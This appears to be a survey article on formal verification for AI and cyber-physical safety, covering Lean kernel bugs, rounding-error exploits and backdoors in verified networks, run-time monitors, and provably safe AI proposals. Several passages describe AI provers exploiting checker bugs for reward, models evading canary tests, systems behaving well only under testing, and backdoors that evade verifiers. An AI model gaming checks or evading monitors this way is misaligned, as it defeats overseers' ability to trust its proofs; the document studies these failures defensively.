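The systems also differ in what code their kernels include. A mistake in the code that defines data types is a soundness bug in Lean but only a nuisance in HOL. One bug can also yield more than one proof of False. An OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from the equality bug alone, so seven proofs of False could come from fewer than seven bugs.

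The bugs differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Hulin's bug required malicious code in the kernel's own process, and the memory bug required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The Collatz bug had neither requirement and could get past the tool that Lean recommended for untrusted proofs. A regulator choosing a checker would learn more from the number of bugs that could get past the regulator's own procedure than from the total number of bugs.

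### Honest mistakes and adversarial provers

According to Lean's notes of 14 September 2026, Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code. An engineer who uses Lean to check an honest proof about a controller is therefore unlikely to trigger them, but an adversary can search for such a bug and then use it every time.

An AI prover can act like an adversary without anyone intending it. Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, rewarding each proof that the checker accepts. If the checker has a bug, exploiting it earns the same reward as a real proof and may be much easier. A thread in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive suggests mixing in "canaries", statements known to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it must have a bug. For safety certificates, the original, unsafe disc would make a good canary. The thread also warns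 that if developers discard every model that "proves" a canary, they may end up with models that exploit bugs but avoid canaries.

Good checking tools help only if someone runs them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It argues that a Lean check is strong evidence, but that AI-generated code needs some further tests first. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run these tests on many of the papers.

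Checkers for learned certificates can be much simpler than Lean's kernel. Most of the Lean bugs were in features for general mathematics, such as nested data types and rules for when two expressions are equal. A program that checks Farkas vectors only adds, multiplies and compares numbers, so it needs none of these features. It still relies on an arithmetic library, a compiler and the computer's memory, and in 2026 attackers could have used faults in each of these against Lean.

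## Whether a valid proof covers the deployed system

The arguments about solvers and kernels concern whether a claimed theorem is true. But the theorem is about a mathematical model, so a machine can be unsafe even with a perfect proof checker. The machine's computer rounds numbers that the theorem treats as exact, its motors and tyres only roughly follow the equations, and the definition of "unsafe" may leave something out. If most failures come from these gaps, replacing a solver with a proof checker would do little to make the machine safer.

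### The order of a sum

Most proofs about neural networks concern a function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point. In floating point, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps, as with 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ earlier, and on the precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 either way. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order can depend on the software library, the processor and even the number of inputs the network handles at once.

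In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed how someone who controls only the input can exploit rounding error. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then looked for the permitted change that came closest to altering it, and added tiny random changes until rounding error changed the classification. They had to build separate images for each of five ways the PyTorch library can compute the same kind of layer, because each rounds differently.

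These images are very close to the limit of what the verifier can prove. If the network is fixed and the proof has a margin larger than the rounding error, the attack fails. The margin helps much less if the attacker also supplies the network.

### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the output of the exact network, and practically sound if they are correct for every output that the deployed network could produce. Checking a proof with exact fractions, as Imarabou does, achieves only theoretical soundness.

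To show the difference, they planted backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron computes a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the rest of the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% when the backdoor was active. They ran the order-dependent backdoors in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and one image or ten at a time. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on all the networks.

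| What triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | The chosen precision | 0 of 10 |

With the easiest backdoor, PyTorch on a graphics card got almost every image wrong when it processed them one at a time, but almost every image right in batches of ten. Testing only in batches of ten would have missed the backdoor.

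An attacker needs to choose the weights and know something about the machine that will run them. The defender can make this harder by keeping the machine fixed. A drone's controller usually processes one state at a time on one known chip, so it may always add numbers in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed system. They offer no practically sound verifier for environments where the order can vary. Integer arithmetic also avoids the problem, because the order of an integer sum doesn't affect the result unless a number becomes too large to store.

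### Certification that allows for rounding

A small, formally verified checker can issue false certificates for the same reason. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studies one by Tobler and colleagues that calculates entirely with exact fractions. The checker uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between two of the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads every other score by more than L · ε, changing the input by ε or less cannot alter the classification.

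The limit L is usually too high, which gives the check some slack that might absorb rounding errors. Murray found counterexamples for all three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had tested their certifier, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the normal sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found none. The search therefore found no evidence that rounding makes the exact-arithmetic certificates unreliable in practice for honestly trained networks.

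Changing the weights removed this protection. Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. After the same change, Murray found 204 false certificates on a network for pictures of clothing and 370 on one for colour photographs, though the search could have missed others.

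Murray's own method also accounts for rounding, requiring the winning score to lead by more than L · ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores, both at the input and at every input within ε of it. This rejects all the known false certificates, but it also rejects some valid ones. An engineer can recover some of these before deployment by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring some of the quantities that the method otherwise has to bound. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit arithmetic.

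| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
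| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except for the colour photographs, where the share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% with measurements. The photographs have many more input values, so the inputs are very large compared with the changes that the certificate covers, and rounding errors grow with the inputs. Network size doesn't explain the drop, since the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and lost little.

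With 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding term doesn't reduce the number of inputs the method certifies, but with 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies none. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

A safety certificate has one advantage over these classifiers because its function B normally doesn't run on the machine. Only the checker has to evaluate B accurately. The controller does run on the machine, so rounding in its output changes how the machine moves. If rounding shifts a command by at most 0.001, and each unit of command changes the velocity by at most 2, the velocity is off by at most 0.002. A barrier condition can treat this like any other error in the model. TorchLean's bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic could help establish the limit on rounding.

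### How much model error a barrier can absorb

Suppose the real machine moves with velocity f(x) + e, where f is the model and e is an unknown error whose length never exceeds ε. The error may change from moment to moment. The rate of change of B is then

Ḃ = ∇B · f(x) + ∇B · e.

The second term is largest when e points in the direction in which B rises fastest, and it then equals ε|∇B|. Condition 3 therefore becomes

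∇B(x) · f(x) + ε|∇B(x)| < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

Dividing by |∇B| shows that, at every point of the zero level, the modelled motion must cross inward faster than ε. Multiplying B by 1,000 changes neither the crossing speed nor ε, so this margin doesn't depend on the scale of B, unlike the fixed numerical tolerances discussed earlier.

The safe variant of the disc shows how little error a valid certificate may tolerate. Its velocity is (cos θ − 1.0001) · x, and B(x) = |x|² − 1. On the unit circle, |∇B| is 2 and the modelled Ḃ is at most −0.0002, so the stronger condition is

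−0.0002 + 2ε < 0, or ε < 0.0001.

Now suppose the real system also drifts steadily to the right at 0.0002, about 0.01% of its top speed on the circle. At (1, 0), the modeled dynamics move the state inward at 0.0001 and the drift moves it outward at 0.0002. The radius grows as 2 − e^(−0.0001t) and reaches the unsafe value of 1.1 after about 1,054 time units. The real system is therefore unsafe, even though the original proof is still correct and every kernel would accept it.

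Someone has to supply the value of ε. If it is too small, the proof doesn't cover the deployed system, and if it is too large, there may be no certificate. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system could be arbitrarily far from the model.

### Verified networks that let aircraft collide

A proof can also leave out the physical system altogether. Many verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, the 45 collision-avoidance networks on which Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proofs. One such property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property concerns a single output of a network, whereas whether the aircraft collide depends on how they move and on the commands the networks give over the following minutes.

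Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They made the task easy for the system. Sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every command at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same height. The analysis works backwards:

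1. It divides all possible collision states into 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It rounds those earlier states to a grid and runs the network on each grid point. It keeps only the states in which the network would have given the command that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

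If a chain reaches that distance, the rounded system can go from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the case with the original networks and no rounding, and usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn back into it. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, as the measured angle jumped from −180° to 180°.

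The verifiers' results were correct, but the proved properties can all hold in a system that causes collisions, so a better proof checker would not have helped.

The fault would have been hard to find by random simulation too. On average, 17 of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height ended in a collision, a rate of about 0.001%. The 13,809 runs that can bound a failure rate at 0.1% would have had about an 85% chance of including no collisions. When the difference in height was shrinking, the average was only 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, so most batches of that size would have included none.

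Bak and Tran did prove that no collision is possible in the rounded system for part of the speed range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes to compute. It applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way before running the networks. The proof also covers positions only at one-second intervals. Two fast aircraft flying towards each other can together cover more than 2,000 feet in that time, enough to cross the whole collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

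### Contracts for a network controller

Another approach first proves facts about the physics, then checks whether the network's behavior is consistent with them. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. An engineer uses them to prove that a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them, is safe.

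*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a simple car. The car's position p must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any v with p + Tv > 0. Until the next decision, the position stays between p and p + Tv, which are both positive. Each round therefore ends with p > 0, so the same reasoning applies to the next round, and the car stays safe indefinitely. If T is 0.5 seconds and the car is at 2 metres, the controller may choose any velocity above −4 metres per second.

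All that remains is to check that the network N satisfies

p + T · N(p) > 0 for every p > 0.

This question involves no motion or time, so a network verifier can answer it. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove in general that if a sound verifier finds no state in the region covered by the safety proof where the network leaves the envelope, the network and the physical model together are safe for an unlimited time. The method needs no learned certificate, because the region comes from the proof about the physics. Finding that proof first is realistic for cars and aircraft that control theorists have studied for years, but may not be for a new kind of robot.

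Realistic envelopes contain polynomials and many separate cases, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that splits each verification problem into simpler ones. They tested it on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with a separate network for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, the tool proved two of the eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions for each of the other six. In one example, a network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two networks proved safe for level flight had counterexamples.

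These networks have only 270 ReLU neurons each. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a sound verifier, and the tool relies on nnenum, one of the verifiers penalized in the 2026 competition.

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to cars on a motorway and found another kind of mismatch. The networks had trained in a simulator that didn't match the case study's written specification. The researchers tried to fix the differences, but verification still revealed many unsafe decisions by the networks. If the simulator is wrong, a controller can do well in every simulated run and still be unsafe in the system the specification describes.

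### Monitoring the model at run time

A program called a monitor can check each decision just before the machine carries it out, instead of checking every state in advance. ModelPlex generates monitors from a proof in differential dynamic logic, and it also generates a proof that the monitors are correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the monitor as sitting between the controller and the actuators, where it can replace a bad decision with a safe one.

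Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m, and the controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. To prevent an overflow, f must not exceed (m − x)/ε. If the maximum is 10, the level is 9.5 and the controller acts every 2 seconds, the highest permitted flow is 0.25. If the controller outputs 0.5, the monitor rejects that value before any valve moves.

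A second monitor checks whether the tank behaves as the model predicts. At a flow of 0.25, the level should be 9.75 after one second. If the sensor reads 9.9, something is adding water that the model doesn't include, and the safety proof no longer applies to this tank. The monitor then starts a fallback, such as draining the tank at full speed. Real monitors have to allow small deviations, or ordinary sensor noise would trigger them constantly.

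According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a fallback can fully correct a violation whose cause has had no lasting physical effect, such as a bad command that never reached the motors. If the system's physical behavior has already departed from the model, the fallback is safe only if the departure has a known limit. ModelPlex tests the model itself, whereas Henzinger and colleagues' run-time monitor, discussed earlier, checks whether the certificate holds in the states ahead and relies on its model of the system being correct.

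Checking decisions at run time also closes the arithmetic gap for the network. The monitor checks the network's actual output, so it doesn't matter whether rounding, a backdoor or poor training produced it. However, the machine needs a safe fallback, and frequent interventions make it less useful. A variant called justified speculative control reduces these drawbacks by letting the machine take the action that the network ranks highest among those the envelope permits.

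### From the proof to machine code

A monitor is a program too, and its compiled version could differ from the formula in the proof. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of proofs that connects the two:

1. The engineer proves the model safe in KeYmaera X.
2. VeriPhy generates a "sandbox", a program that runs the untrusted controller, monitors its decisions and the physics, and switches to the fallback when necessary.
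3. A separate proof checker, which the researchers verified in Isabelle, rechecks the KeYmaera X proof.
4. The sandbox replaces each real number with a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. If the bounds are too far apart to decide whether a command is permitted, it uses the fallback.
5. The verified CakeML compiler translates the sandbox into machine code.

The result was tested on a small robot that drives towards an obstacle. The robot moves at up to 25 centimetres per second and makes a decision at least every 0.22 seconds, so it may keep driving only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away. One of the test controllers was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 centimetres rather than 5.5, because the robot measures the distance only about five times per second, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from the obstacle.

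VeriPhy covers more of the steps between the theorem and the running machine than any other method described here, but it still leaves a lot to trust. The table compares it with the other two remedies.

| Remedy | What it establishes | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and network verification | The modelled system is safe for an unlimited time | The theorem prover, the network verifier, exact arithmetic, the physical model |
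| ModelPlex monitors | The controller and the physics have stayed within the model so far | The sensors, the compiled monitor, a limit on how far the physics can depart from the model |
| VeriPhy | The machine code of the monitor matches the proof | The cores of two provers and a hand translation between them, a parser, an arithmetic solver, separation of the controller's memory from the sandbox's, the sensors and actuators |

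The two prover cores total about 12,000 lines. The arithmetic solver matters because differential dynamic logic relies on an outside program to decide statements about real numbers. Such programs can produce proofs, but Bohrer and colleagues left these out because they were too slow for large problems, so one step in this chain still depends on the solver's result.

### Bugs outside the theorem

In the verified compression program lean-zip, a theorem and its proof are both correct but cover less than users might expect. Ten AI agents wrote the program in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for any file smaller than one gigabyte. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the program. The author removed the proofs and documentation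 and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code. The agent ran about 106 million test inputs over roughly 19 hours.

It found no memory errors in the verified code. The two bugs it did find were elsewhere:

- **The archive reader.** A ZIP file's header states how much data follows, and lean-zip believed it. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program.
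- **The Lean runtime.** To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far beyond the end of the reserved memory. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that point.

The first bug is a gap in the specification, and the second is in code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Lean's kernel had checked the proofs correctly. As with the CompCert compiler, testing found bugs only in the unverified parts.

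The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. It doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program whose "compress" and "decompress" functions both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. Nor does it cover damaged or malicious files, which lean-zip's compressor would never produce. A barrier certificate can have the same weakness. If the unsafe set includes collisions with walls but not with people, the proof can be correct and the robot can still hit people. For general AI systems, writing down everything that counts as harm would be far harder.

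### Testing the assumptions

Defenders of formal proof reply that every safety argument has assumptions, and that a proof at least forces people to write many of them down, so that others can test them. In VeriPhy, for example, the description of what the sensors, actuators and outside controller must do takes about 150 lines, and monitors test the physical assumptions in every control cycle. In simulations, the monitors detected large disturbances and obstacles that moved in ways the model didn't allow. In the motorway example, a precise model exposed errors in a simulator that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Anyone who knew which parts of lean-zip had proofs could have guessed where to look for bugs.

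This reply is convincing for assumptions that someone has stated. But lean-zip's theorem has no explicit assumption about the runtime's memory functions, and a proof about a real-number network has none about the order of additions. Researchers found these assumptions by attacking the deployed programs.

Some stated assumptions are also hard to test with the machine's existing sensors. Suppose the water tank's sensor always reads 0.5 too low. The readings rise and fall exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor detects no violation, yet the tank overflows when the sensor reads 9.5. Detecting the sensor error requires a second sensor or someone measuring the water level by hand.

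Other assumptions can be tested only by sampling. For example, engineers usually have to estimate the limit ε on model error from measurements. If none of 13,809 random test drives exceeds the limit, they can be very confident that at most 0.1% of similar drives would. A proof with a robust margin guarantees safety on every drive that stays within the limit. Because some drives may still exceed it, the safety claim about the real machine is statistical, even if a verified kernel has checked every step of the proof.

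## What proposals for provably safe AI would have to trust

Some researchers want to apply the rule behind proof-carrying code to AI in general, so that a system may act only if a checker has accepted a proof that its actions are safe. These systems might write software, design molecules or run power grids, so a proof would have to cover much more than a few equations of motion.

### Hardware that runs only proved programs

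The strictest proposal comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They start from the fact that even a very intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, while checking a proof is cheap. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover algorithms and knowledge, usually by training neural networks.
2. AI systems rewrite the results as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. People remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI.
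3. Under a global standard, powerful hardware refuses to run code without such a proof.

Sensitive machines would also contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before every action. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to design a virus with AI and spread it by drone. The design software would output only molecules with a safety proof, the DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof, and the drones would not take off without one.

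In these proposals, AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python. Such a checker removes the neural network, the code generator and the proof search from the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the Python interpreter and processor that run the checker, the specification, the formal model of the hardware and its attackers, and the sensors that detect tampering.

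Tegmark and Omohundro list several of these remaining layers as open problems. They want a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, so that it can erase its secret keys in time. They also acknowledge that parts that self-destruct during an attack would give attackers an easy way to disable the device.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title partly on a theorem by Gödel. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful AI may find that sequence. This is true in principle, but a proof can exist and still be too long to write down. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

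Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a program that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. It also fell short of the plan's standard, because Dafny relies on the solver Z3, which makes its trusted base much larger than a 300-line checker.

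A learned barrier certificate could fit into this plan despite the restriction on neural networks, because the machine does not have to run the function B. A drone's control software could carry B and proof objects for its three conditions, and the drone's hardware could check them before take-off.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors.) Each approach combines three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10:

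| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Standard tests that allow comparisons between systems |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A probabilistic method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
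| 7 | The same, combined with a targeted search for failures |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a formal proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. This range allows all three views of what counts as an adequate check. A sound solver's verdict and a proof object that a kernel accepts both reach level 9. They add in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people can read a checker of a few hundred lines instead of the proof. The 13,809 simulated runs that bound a failure rate at 0.1% come closest to level 8. They fall short of level 9 because an unlucky sample could produce a false bound.

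Proponents of provably safe AI argue that ordinary testing is not enough because it assumes that the system will later face inputs like those in the tests. An AI system that recognises a test could behave well only during testing. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find. In either case, even a very large number of tests might reveal no failures.

World models have levels from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7. A level 7 specification encodes everything that people might want in every context. The unsafe set of a barrier certificate belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties. A better verifier does not raise the level of the world model or the specification, so a system can have a level 9 proof that it meets a level 3 specification.

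A small checker removes the AI system and the proof search from the trusted base, and leaves the world model, the specification and the physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

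With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only about 37%. To guarantee 99% over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 million. As with the limit on a barrier's model error, engineers would have to estimate ε from data.

Learned certificates would be part of the verifier. The paper lists the requirement that a controller keep a system in a safe region among the specifications that engineers already write routinely. A barrier certificate proves that the controller meets this requirement. Two of the paper's co-authors also work on such checks, Abate on FOSSIL and Barrett on Marabou's proofs.

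### Safeguarded AI since the 2025 change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, originally set out to build such a system. ARIA described it as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees intended to resemble those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists £18 million of this for a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

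ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in 2025. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected. A dedicated team was no longer worth the money, Dalrymple said, because general models would probably soon have most of the required abilities.

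The current plan dates from May 2026. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, and therefore no longer tries to establish checked proofs as a condition for deploying powerful AI. It spends the £18 million on open-source tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and also funds applications, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

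Ammann gives learned certificates a more explicit role than the other proposals do. He lists control barrier functions among the kinds of evidence the tools should handle, and wants AI to do the search "while the checker stays small and trusted". Ammann says the tools should store certificates with the models they apply to and use counterexamples in the next round of search, as FOSSIL does. This is the second view, at least as a goal. At present, most neural certificates for nonlinear systems depend on a solver's result, without a proof object that a small checker could check.

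Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A regulator who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system on sale.

The plan also calls for fast, parallel checking, perhaps on the same machines as the language model that writes the proofs. Sharing machines would require strict isolation, since one of the 2026 Lean bugs could be exploited only if the attacker's program ran in the same process as the kernel.

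### Proving only the code around a language model

Other designs check what the language model tries to do, without proving anything about the model itself. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), the model can only propose actions in a fixed format. A small program, with proofs in Lean, then permits or blocks each one. For example, a rule might let an agent delete files only in one folder.

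Koomullil tested this on a simulated file system by injecting unsafe actions. The program blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target, and blocked no harmless actions. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The proofs about the program's rules were correct, but the rules did not cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions, so a better proof checker would not have stopped any of them.

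A second part of the system compares the model's answers with documents it has retrieved. Suppose the model recommends a drug and states that the patient's kidneys work well enough for it, but the drug's label shows that they don't. A score that counts only supporting evidence could still be 95%. Koomullil's program also counts contradictions, and blocks an answer if their weight is too high. On a set of test questions, it caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of the sound answers to catch every contradiction.

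Lean can check the arithmetic of such a score, but not whether a sentence really contradicts a label. Another machine-learning model or a person has to judge that. Koomullil declares five assumptions of this kind as named axioms, so that anyone who lists a proof's axioms can see them. They concern:

- whether two texts mean the same
- whether a text supports or contradicts a claim
- how an answer divides into separate claims
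- how reliable each reasoning step is
- whether samples are independent

This combines the second view with the third. A kernel checks the code, and users have to use their own data to measure how well the rules and assumptions hold.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) takes proof-carrying code as its model but adopts the first view. The agent has to express each action in a formal grammar, and the recipient has to trust a whole SMT solver to decide whether the safety rules allow it.

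*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary that may choose any action, much as reachability analysis assumes the wind may blow in the worst possible way. Its proofs cover only the scripts that the model can call and the code that calls them. Most scripts would only be tested, and only the few with serious consequences, such as those that make payments, would need a proof.

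These designs do not use learned certificates, because deleting a file involves no continuous motion. If an agent steered a vehicle, one of the rules could be a monitor that permits only commands satisfying a barrier condition.

### The layers side by side

The first row below shows what a small checker removes from the trusted base in each proposal, and the other rows show what must still be trusted.

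| Layer | Tegmark and Omohundro | Dalrymple and colleagues | Safeguarded AI | Koomullil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Whatever found the algorithm, the code and the proof | The AI system's training and the proof search | AI agents that write proofs or train certificates | Whatever wrote the proofs about the rules |
| Specification | Requirements for every sensitive device | Acceptable effects on the world | Requirements agreed with the people affected | Rules for each type of action |
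| Model | Hardware and its possible attackers | The system's surroundings, including people | The application, such as a power grid | Five assumptions about language and data |
| Checker | A few hundred lines, plus whatever runs them | Depends on the level | A proof checker and its axioms | Lean's kernel and a program that lists axioms |
| Machine | Chips, tamper detection, sensors | Sensors, actuators, backup systems | The link between the proof and the product | The software that blocks actions |

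A more general AI system needs a larger specification and model. For the car that follows a straight line, they consist of two short equations and a few numbers, but for a household robot they would have to include how people move and what can hurt them.

### World models and the definition of harm

Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could rarely obtain data about the starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees.

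Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three answers to this objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for many ways people might behave. An AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

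Under the first answer, if the model allows pedestrians to jump in front of a car at any moment, the only provably safe car may be one that never moves. The second answer overlooks that an attacker needs a model accurate enough for one plan to succeed, while a safety proof needs one that covers everything the system might do. The third answer is correct, but it applies equally to approaches without proofs.

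Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This shows how much good models can help, but engineers achieved most of that improvement without machine-checked proofs.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals that require specifications about biology. He says that scientists do not know the function of about 40% of the RNA in humans, and that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

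How serious this objection is depends on what the proof has to show. Tegmark and Omohundro's virus example needs a proof that a new molecule is safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds is surely right about that case. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. But they suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That proof only has to show that the machine compares every order with a list, which existing methods could do. The machine could still make a new pathogen that is not on the list.

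Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety, and argues that anyone who built it instead of generally capable AI would fall behind competitors. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks are better at learning algorithms than at running them, so a verified program with the same abilities need not be slower. Their argument would be much stronger if someone had extracted such a program from a large language model, and the addition example is very far from that.

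### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro answered Dickson in a comment under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that people will probably face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, which makes proofs more necessary, and that AI systems will become much better at mathematics, which makes proofs easier to produce.

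The argument about adversaries is strongest for software, because an AI may easily find flaws that no human attacker would have found, and because a formal model can describe most of what a program does. Ammann also cites some practical evidence from HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

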